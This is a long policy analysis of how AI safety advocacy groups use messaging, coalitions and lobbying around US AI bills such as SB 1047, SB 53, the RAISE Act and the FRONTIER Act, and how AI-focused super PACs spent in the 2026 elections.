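Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at the Seismic Foundation, write in a paper with their co-authors that public concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. Part of their evidence is the foundation's own 2025 survey. Critics of extinction messaging sometimes cite a different figure from the foundation, a supposed fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

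The two claims can't both be right if they refer to the same question. The foundation's survey took place in June 2025, so the 67% probably came from an earlier poll that may have used different wording or covered different countries. Measuring a trend reliably would require asking comparable samples the same question in both years.

Small differences in how pollsters count answers can produce a gap this large. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 American adults that summer. About 31% were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A pollster could report concern at 31%, 58% or 85%, depending on which answers it counted.

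Other polls show growing unease about AI in general. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by TechSpot (2026). Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year (Gallup, 2026). Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports a smaller rise in concern, from 30% to 33%, in surveys by the nonprofit Fathom. None of these questions was specifically about losing control, so the results can't disprove the fall from 67% to 36%. But they make it less likely that the public has stopped worrying, and a group shouldn't abandon a message because of that one comparison.

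### Different messages for different audiences

ControlAI's results with lawmakers seem to contradict the message tests. The group talks to them openly about extinction, yet about half of those it briefed gave their support, according to lgonza's assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026).

Lawmakers may well respond differently from the public, but the evidence doesn't establish this. National security is part of their job, and they can propose a law, whereas a voter may feel powerless to prevent extinction. However, the lawmakers also had 45 minutes with a trained lobbyist, while people in the American test read a line or two. ControlAI's success rate also excludes everyone who refused a meeting. Nobody has briefed a random half of Parliament on jobs and the other half on extinction, so a jobs briefing might have won more signatures.

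Averages can also hide a message's effect on the people a campaign most needs. ControlAI has roughly 50,000 British subscribers, about 0.1% of the country's adults. A message can recruit that many while leaving almost everyone else unmoved. Small groups need a few thousand committed people to write letters and attend meetings, so they can use a message that most people ignore. To make AI an election issue, they need one that works on ordinary voters.

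The best message also depends on what the group is asking for. Suppose $10,000 of ads about jobs attracts 2,000 new supporters, and $10,000 of ads about extinction attracts 1,000. If a third of the first group and four-fifths of the second write letters in favour of banning superintelligence, the jobs ads produce about 670 letters and the extinction ads 800. More of the first group might write in favour of a bill on reporting AI incidents, and the jobs ads could easily produce more letters for that bill than the extinction ads.

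Groups can test their messages before committing most of their money. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $52,750 for message experiments in the United States and Britain, including six months of a researcher's salary. That is less than half of what 80,000 Hours spent on one video. A group with its own mailing list could run a simpler test on its supporters for far less.

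## Coalitions and the AI bills they fought over

Unions, parents' groups and musicians' associations have members across the United States who worry about AI for their own reasons. An AI safety group that forms a coalition with them can gain some of their influence without recruiting their members, but it has to work with partners who want different laws. So far these coalitions have been much better at stopping bills than at passing them.

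### What a small group gains and gives up

Coalition partners can be far larger than any AI safety group. The AFL-CIO sent Congress its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* on behalf of 15 million workers, about 100 times the number of Americans on ControlAI's mailing list. Few of those workers will contact a lawmaker about AI, but a representative with thousands of union members in the district has a reason to read the letter.

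Partners can also give a group access to the other party. A Republican aide who distrusts technology campaigners may listen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has signed letters alongside AI safety groups. Members can divide the work too, with one drafting amendments while another briefs reporters.

A coalition needs someone to join calls, negotiate wording and collect signatures. Suppose this takes one employee a day a week, and that employee costs as much as one at the Center for AI Policy did. The work would then cost about $32,000 a year, enough for the Center to have held seven congressional meetings.

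A coalition's demands also tend to shrink to what all its members can accept. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces in full a letter that more than 100 organisations signed in May 2025 against a ban on state AI laws. Most of the letter concerns hiring, housing, healthcare and children. It mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons only at the end of one long sentence, and doesn't mention human extinction. The signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the same bill.

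Coalitions also suffer from free-riding, which the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a coalition defeats a bad bill, every opponent benefits, including those who did nothing. Kevin Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999), based on interviews with lobbyists, found that a small core of members usually does most of the work, while others join mainly to show their supporters that they are involved. A letter with 100 names may therefore be the work of three or four organisations. A small group that joins the core can influence the strategy, but it will also do a lot of work on behalf of the other members.

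Research on other issues suggests that partners with different interests are worth some of this trouble. Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) examined lobbying positions on thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The variety of supporters predicted this better than their number or their campaign donations. But groups may also be quicker to support bills that already look likely to advance.

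Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Those that combined businesses with nonprofits did better on prominent issues but not on quieter ones, where reaching agreement may be less worth the effort. AI is now prominent enough for a mixed coalition to help, but few businesses want strict AI laws.

### Two bills in California

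| Fight | Main supporters | Main opponents | How the text changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, Economic Security Project Action | OpenAI, Google, Meta, eight members of Congress | Lost its new regulator and some penalties | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Encode AI, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action; later Anthropic | Business and technology trade associations | Gained transparency duties, then lost audits | Signed, September 2025 |
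| RAISE Act, New York | Encode AI, Secure AI Project and others | Technology trade associations, a super PAC | Lost its ban on releasing dangerous models; fines cut | Signed, December 2025 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, Congress | Republican leaders, technology investors and trade associations | More than 130 groups, state attorneys general, some Republican governors | Cut from ten years to five, with exemptions | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |

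California makes it unusually easy to see who is behind a bill. When an outside organisation proposes a bill or leads the campaign for it, legislative staff name that organisation as the bill's "sponsor" in their published analyses. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: two AI safety groups and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

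SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against it, and eight Californian members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Some prominent academics also feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use and modify.

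Wiener and the sponsors weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. In August 2024 they dropped a proposed state regulator and limited when the attorney general could seek penalties. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the bill. In the weeks before Newsom's decision, actors and AI company employees signed public letters urging him to approve it, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

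In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered the most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He may have believed this, but he may also have been influenced by the companies, senior Democrats or the industry's importance to California's economy. The sponsors can reasonably take credit for getting a detailed bill through both chambers. Their direct lobbying worked while legislators controlled the text, but public letters couldn't make up for their weaker access to the governor.

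Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and two of the three outside sponsors were essentially the same as for SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill through its Californian affiliate. The bill originally contained whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing facilities. In July, Wiener added a requirement that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this emphasis on transparency as partly a response to the fight over SB 1047, which had included liability for developers. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in September, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

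The coalition hardly changed between the two bills, so it can't explain why one failed and the other became law. The second bill was much milder. After the veto, Newsom had appointed an expert panel, and its June 2025 report recommended more transparency. This gave him a reason to approve a bill built on the panel's advice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The sponsors deserve credit for having a bill ready when the panel reported, but all these changes happened together and nobody can say which mattered most.

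Being a visible sponsor also has risks. While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena Encode AI, a group with three full-time staff, for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Responding to such a subpoena can take up much of a three-person group's time.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it to require safety plans and incident reports and to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. New York doesn't officially list a bill's outside sponsors, as California does. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project promoted the bill, but the public record doesn't show which parts of the text came from them.

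Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, which gives opponents another chance to weaken it. Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers still have only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

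In November, the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first target. Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that this had "quite plausibly guaranteed" Hochul would sign, because the bill now stood for resistance to big technology companies. If so, the opponents' mistake did more for the bill than any safety group's campaign. But the attack didn't save the stricter text, and Hochul might have signed the amended bill anyway, since it gave companies few duties beyond those they already faced in California.

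### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill in May 2025. The Senate can pass budget bills with a simple majority, so the moratorium didn't need Democratic votes. A House committee approved it on 14 May and the House passed the whole bill by one vote on 22 May, leaving opponents little time to organise. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

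The Senate gave opponents of the moratorium another six weeks. Senate rules restrict budget bills to fiscal matters, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Opposition was broad and had many reasons behind it, as the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* indicates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that there was no plan for a federal response, while the consumer group Public Citizen warned that states would have to choose between protecting residents and getting them broadband.

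On 29 June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. The coalition did not split, although the exemptions offered some members what they wanted. Common Sense Media (2025), the largest child-safety group involved, rejected the deal the next day, complaining that the senators had written it without consulting the group. More than 130 organisations, with Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation listed first, also asked the Senate that day to remove the moratorium. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on 1 July.

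The coalition was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was likely to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose musicians rely on a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and they could reach Republican senators far more easily than an AI safety group could. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise and publicise the opposition, but the music industry and state officials probably had more influence on Blackburn.

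### Preemption returns

Republican leaders tried again within five months. On 20 November 2025 they began a last-minute attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Leading the Future backed the effort with a three-week, $10 million campaign. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), unions asked Congress to keep preemption out of the bill. Whistleblower groups supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) they rejected any deal that would secure the act by giving up state powers. They pointed out that without state AI laws, employees would have few violations to report.

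House leaders gave up on 2 December. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a team at the Justice Department to contest them in court, and made states ineligible for some federal broadband money if their AI laws were "onerous". The states kept legislating. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

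In June 2026 the White House was reportedly working on a new deal that would offer child-safety and digital-likeness laws in exchange for preemption of some state AI rules, according to *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026). The industry's allies were also forming coalitions. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity organised a letter asking for targeted, temporary preemption. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains the letter as a response to overlapping state rules.

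The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It contained much more regulation than the earlier preemption attempts. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have gained powers over audits. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and Trahan had supported more oversight, so both made substantial concessions, as LawAI noted.

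In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, more than 130 signatories told Congress to reject the draft bill. The bill's sponsors said that states could still regulate how companies deployed AI. The signatories answered that the distinction between deploying AI and developing it would not hold up in court. To stop a model explaining how to build a bioweapon, a company mostly has to change how it trains the model, so a rule about the model's behaviour could count as a rule about development. Companies wouldn't need to win, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case to avoid years of litigation.

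Safety specialists were less united. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

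Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Four other members from both parties joined them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but it would leave more of the states' other laws alone than the earlier one. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws fully in place. A federal law of this kind is often called a floor, because states can add to it but not go below it.

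### The federal bills and the groups around them

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Led by | Effect on state laws | Main safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
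| Great American AI Act, June draft | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Published safety plans |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Blocks new state duties in three areas | Independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Trahan (D) | Stronger laws survive | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Stronger laws survive | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards |
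| MONITOR Act, 3 December | Senator Schiff (D) | Stronger laws survive | Government approval before release |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, so officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which AI may change a great deal.

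Unlike California, Congress doesn't record outside sponsors, so it is hard to establish what part groups played in writing these bills. The record is clearest for the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited seven weeks of comments from outside organisations with narrowing the preemption and sharpening the rules on audits and reporting. The office then collected praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*. Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, though it still saw important problems. Bullock, who had judged the draft harmful, called the new bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere.

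A group that praises a bill did not necessarily help write it. The nonprofit Fathom may have had more influence than most, because it promotes a competitive market of independent evaluators, and both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on such organisations. However, no public document confirms that Fathom supplied the text. Advertisements by Americans for Responsible Innovation may also have pushed Trahan to narrow the preemption. If they did, media pressure and private comments both contributed to that change.

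There is even less evidence on the other two bills. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still taking advice from "experts and safety leaders" but named none (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline resembles a letter that 20 organisations sent to the Senate on 16 September, calling for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories may have influenced the three representatives, or both groups may have drawn the same lessons from that summer's AI incidents.

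Schiff was already moving in this direction three days before the September letter, when Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Schiff credited four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers. Some of those experts may work for advocacy groups, but Schiff didn't identify them.

### Blocking a law and passing one

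Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in autumn 2025 that safety groups were drawing the wrong lesson from defeating the moratorium. A ban on state AI laws threatens every group's favourite law, so child-safety groups, unions and safety advocates can all oppose it without agreeing on anything else, but they divide when they have to choose a law to pass. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht saw no good reason for a group worried about jobs to support a frontier AI bill when it could support one about jobs.

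As a rough illustration, suppose a coalition has five members who decide independently. If each has a 95% chance of opposing a moratorium, all five will oppose it 77% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of supporting a particular safety bill, all five will support it 8% of the time.

Safety groups could try to add a clause on frontier AI to someone else's bill, but Leicht expected such clauses to be dropped in the final negotiations. A super PAC might not manage to stop a popular bill on child safety, but it could push to remove one clause that few voters cared about. The safety groups' partners would then have to decide whether to risk their own bill to save that clause. Leicht also expected safety groups to lose influence within the coalition as larger organisations took up AI.

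Leicht proposed a trade in which industry would get broad preemption of state AI laws and safety groups would get narrow but strong federal rules for frontier AI. He wanted the two sides to negotiate quietly and soon, while industry was still strong enough to deliver its side. Waiting might stop industry from getting what it wanted, but he doubted it would get safety groups a law.

His critics thought the safety side would get better terms by waiting. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that each failed attempt would force the industry to concede more next time, because AI was becoming less popular and politicians would grow more nervous about exempting the companies from state rules. On this view, a group that accepted preemption early would give up the states' powers for too little in return.

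Events have supported the critics on the terms of a deal. In 2025 Congress considered preemption with almost nothing in return. A year later it had a bipartisan draft with real safety rules, then a bill with narrower preemption, and finally three proposals that left stronger state laws in place. The coalition's refusals probably contributed, but Bullock dates much of the change to April 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the Trump administration. Democrats also won the House in November. Both events would have strengthened the case for regulation even if the coalition had done less.

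But none of these bills has become law, and better terms for the safety side may have made a deal harder to reach. In a review of past preemption, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress most often acts when industry fears multiplying state laws more than a single federal rule. A federal floor removes much of industry's reason to compromise, because companies would have to follow the federal rule while any state could still pass stricter laws. Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act when it limited state laws but hasn't formally joined the revised version. If the safety side lost its Republican partner by winning better terms, those terms may help it less than they seem to, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

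Leicht was too pessimistic about the partners' loyalty. Common Sense Media turned down exemptions for children's laws in 2025, and whistleblower groups refused a trade that would have passed their own bill. But both were defending state laws they valued, and no partner has yet had to risk its own bill to save a clause on superintelligence.

The September 2026 letter is a better test, because its signatories asked for something new. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies joined safety groups in warning of "plausibly existential risks to humanity". This is more agreement than Leicht expected. But only 20 organisations signed, compared with more than 130 that had opposed the Great American AI Act, and just eight were in both groups. The big unions that had opposed the Act did not sign the letter. The 20 also endorsed principles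 rather than a particular bill, so they avoided the details that usually divide coalitions.

The state laws suggest that a group can get a bill passed without the whole blocking coalition. SB 53 had three official sponsors and the support of one large developer, and mainly needed other organisations not to oppose it. If a bill needs active support from only two of the five members in the earlier example, and each of the other three has a 90% chance of not opposing it, its chances rise from 8% to 26%. Leicht's argument is therefore stronger against trying to get 130 organisations behind one bill than against a few groups writing a narrow bill, looking for sponsors in both parties and asking their larger allies not to object.

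That approach still needs allies who can accept the result. Trahan and Obernolte had a narrow bill of this kind in July, and Encode AI and Leicht both praised it. So did the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists as an ally of Leading the Future. The bill was close to the bargain Leicht had proposed, though with much less preemption. The trade group CCIA wasn't among the organisations that praised it, and Trahan changed the bill four months later, before it had passed the House. Nobody can know whether the July version would have become law if safety groups had united behind it.

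The Pro-Human AI Coalition is trying to turn a broad alliance into a lasting one. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its founders come from the Future of Life Institute, the technology nonprofit Project Liberty and the consultancy Ergo Impact. It plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages and build alternatives to the largest companies' AI systems. It could also save small groups money by sharing research. But it presents its goal as AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", a phrase members can interpret in many ways, and its public description of its work doesn't commit them to any bill. Until it asks them to support one, nobody will know whether they agree on more than the members of the blocking coalitions did.

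## Election spending and its effect on small groups

By attacking Alex Bores over New York's RAISE Act, the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future also warned every other legislator who might write an AI bill. The industry's opponents then set up their own super PACs. Small groups now lobby politicians who have to consider how an AI bill might affect their next campaign.

### How the threat of spending works

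An individual can give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, but can give a super PAC any amount, as Cameron (2026) explains in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*. The super PAC can't pass the money to the candidate or coordinate with the campaign, so it mostly buys advertising. Super PACs have to name their donors, but some nonprofits that spend on elections don't, and critics call their spending "dark money". Both kinds of spending have grown since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, and Campaign Legal Center argues that they affect which policies the winners support.

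Money can change a politician's behaviour even if nobody spends it. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modelled an interest group that offers to fund a candidate who supports its policy and threatens to fund the opponent of one who doesn't. Suppose backing the policy would lose a candidate as many votes as $300,000 of advertising could win back. A $50,000 donation alone wouldn't persuade that candidate. But if the group would otherwise give the opponent $1 million, the candidate does better by accepting the donation and backing the policy, and the group spends only $50,000.

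Election spending affects what a small group's lobbyist can achieve in a meeting. A lawmaker may accept every argument for a bill and still decline to sponsor it, because staying silent on AI loses few votes and avoids an industry-funded attack. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (September 2026) reported a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI for this reason. If lawmakers stop fearing the industry's money, or start to think that accepting its help will lose them votes, the same briefing is more likely to persuade one to sponsor the bill. Constituents' letters and local press coverage also matter more when a lawmaker is under threat, because they suggest that some voters would reward taking the risk.

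### The three networks of 2026

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one federal law overriding state laws | Mostly won safe seats; lost three competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI, with support in both parties | 10 of 17 candidates won, by its own count |
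| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a political liability | All 11 targets lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz run an investment firm, and Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

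This arrangement can produce ads that may help a candidate win but give voters no information about AI policy. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another ad called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

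Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are populist groups that focus on defeating candidates. They object mainly to who controls AI, according to Gage, while Public First's backers worry more that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates, according to a Transformer tracker that Gage cites. Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million of this, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The industry spends far more than safety groups on lobbying, but on this measure its opponents outspent it by about 60% in the elections.

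### Why the totals differ

Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, almost $19 million above the tracker's total for all the safety and populist super PACs combined. The tracker counts only independent expenditures, which are payments for communications that openly support or oppose a candidate. Public First's figure probably includes other costs, such as its nonprofit's issue advertising, staff and gifts to other organisations. In October, for example, it gave $3 million to a separate super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

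Other totals cover different spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a second tracker's total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million from safety groups and individual donors by mid-October.

All these totals predate the reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December, which cover their finances up to 23 November. Those reports should show late donors and running costs, but they are less likely to change the advertising totals much, because super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two.

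Even the highest of these totals, $72.3 million, was only about 2% of what outside groups spent on the year's House and Senate races, which was $3.69 billion according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

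Bores lost the primary, as Leading the Future wanted, but the group may not get the policy it wanted. Hashim and Irwin point out that Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The result also doesn't show that the attack on Bores worked, because he had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him and might have lost even if neither side had spent anything.

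Legislators elsewhere may have learned that writing an AI bill can bring an $8 million campaign against them, but also $15 million in support. Nobody has measured how many bills this contest discouraged or encouraged.

### A Democratic wave and well-chosen targets

All the candidates opposed by the two populist groups lost in the November election, including six targeted by Tomorrow Together and five by Guardrails Alliance. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, so they had ten targets between them. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

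If each of the ten had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all ten would lose about 35% of the time, even if their results were independent. A national wave makes that more likely, because it moves many races in the same direction. The groups also improved their chances by picking vulnerable opponents. For its first campaign, which cost $1.2 million, Guardrails looked in competitive districts for candidates to oppose who had Leading the Future's support.

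A group's win rate can be a poor measure of its contribution, as in Ohio. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all its races, so its advertising could hardly have been the main reason Brown won.

Jimmy Gomez of California is the only target whose defeat the Democratic wave can't explain, because he is a Democrat. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist who had pledged to refuse Leading the Future's money. The attack on his AI industry support may have helped her, though voters could have preferred her for many other reasons.

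Public First's results also followed party lines. The best-known Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI regulation, those Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by the two largest AI networks had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Supporting a certain winner can earn goodwill and improve a super PAC's win rate. White found that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Another explanation comes from Chamon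 and Kaplan's model, which predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mostly to candidates who will win easily, since those candidates will be in office to return the favour.

### How far advertising moves votes

Campaign advertising usually has a small effect. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers elections between 2000 and 2018. One of its methods was to compare neighbouring places in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads. Advertising affected results at every level, but much more in races below the presidency, where voters know less about the candidates.

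HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* reports the team's estimate that a campaign gains 0.2 percentage points for every 1,000 ads it runs beyond its opponent's total. At that rate, a campaign would need 5,000 extra ads to gain one point, although the same number should have a larger effect in a House race than in a presidential one. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, Vavreck says that even small effects can matter in a close race.

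Field experiments have been more discouraging. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them, most of which tested canvassing, phone calls or mail. On average, these efforts had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. The AI networks therefore had their best chance of changing results in the primaries, where Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million, according to Sledge. They put about two-fifths of that into Bores's race.

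Candidates' own advertising may have done more to make AI a political issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads on holding technology companies to account. It found only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for this message unless their research showed it worked. The spending is good evidence that campaigns believed the message worked, but they may have been copying one another. The ads were also mostly about the cost of living and political corruption, so they won't necessarily help a bill on testing frontier models.

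### What the election could change

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Voters could name several issues, so the 56% figure doesn't show how many would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

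Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that the election may decide AI policy, though he accepts that AI wasn't the deciding issue for most voters. Writing the morning after the election, he thought Democrats could hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Hashim also expects lawmakers to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after the PACs' poor results. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act.

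The Senate arithmetic is plausible, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on Hashim's numbers Democrats would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because the defeat could weaken the advisers who opposed regulation, and because AI companies are becoming less hostile to it. Both reasons are guesses, and the people involved could easily react differently. Leading the Future also has more than $20 million left and says it will return in 2028, so lawmakers still have some reason to fear it, though less than before.

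### What a small group can still do

A group with a budget under $2 million a year can't match this spending. Its entire budget would cover less than a quarter of the cost of the campaign against Bores, and charities can't take sides in elections. But groups can get candidates to state a position in several ways that require little more than staff time.

The boycott campaign QuitGPT brought together more than 50 grassroots organisations to ask politicians to pledge to reject support from the super PAC Leading the Future. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats, have signed, according to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*. The pledge doesn't commit them to support any law. Super PACs spend independently of candidates, so those who sign can denounce Leading the Future's ads but can't stop it from running them.

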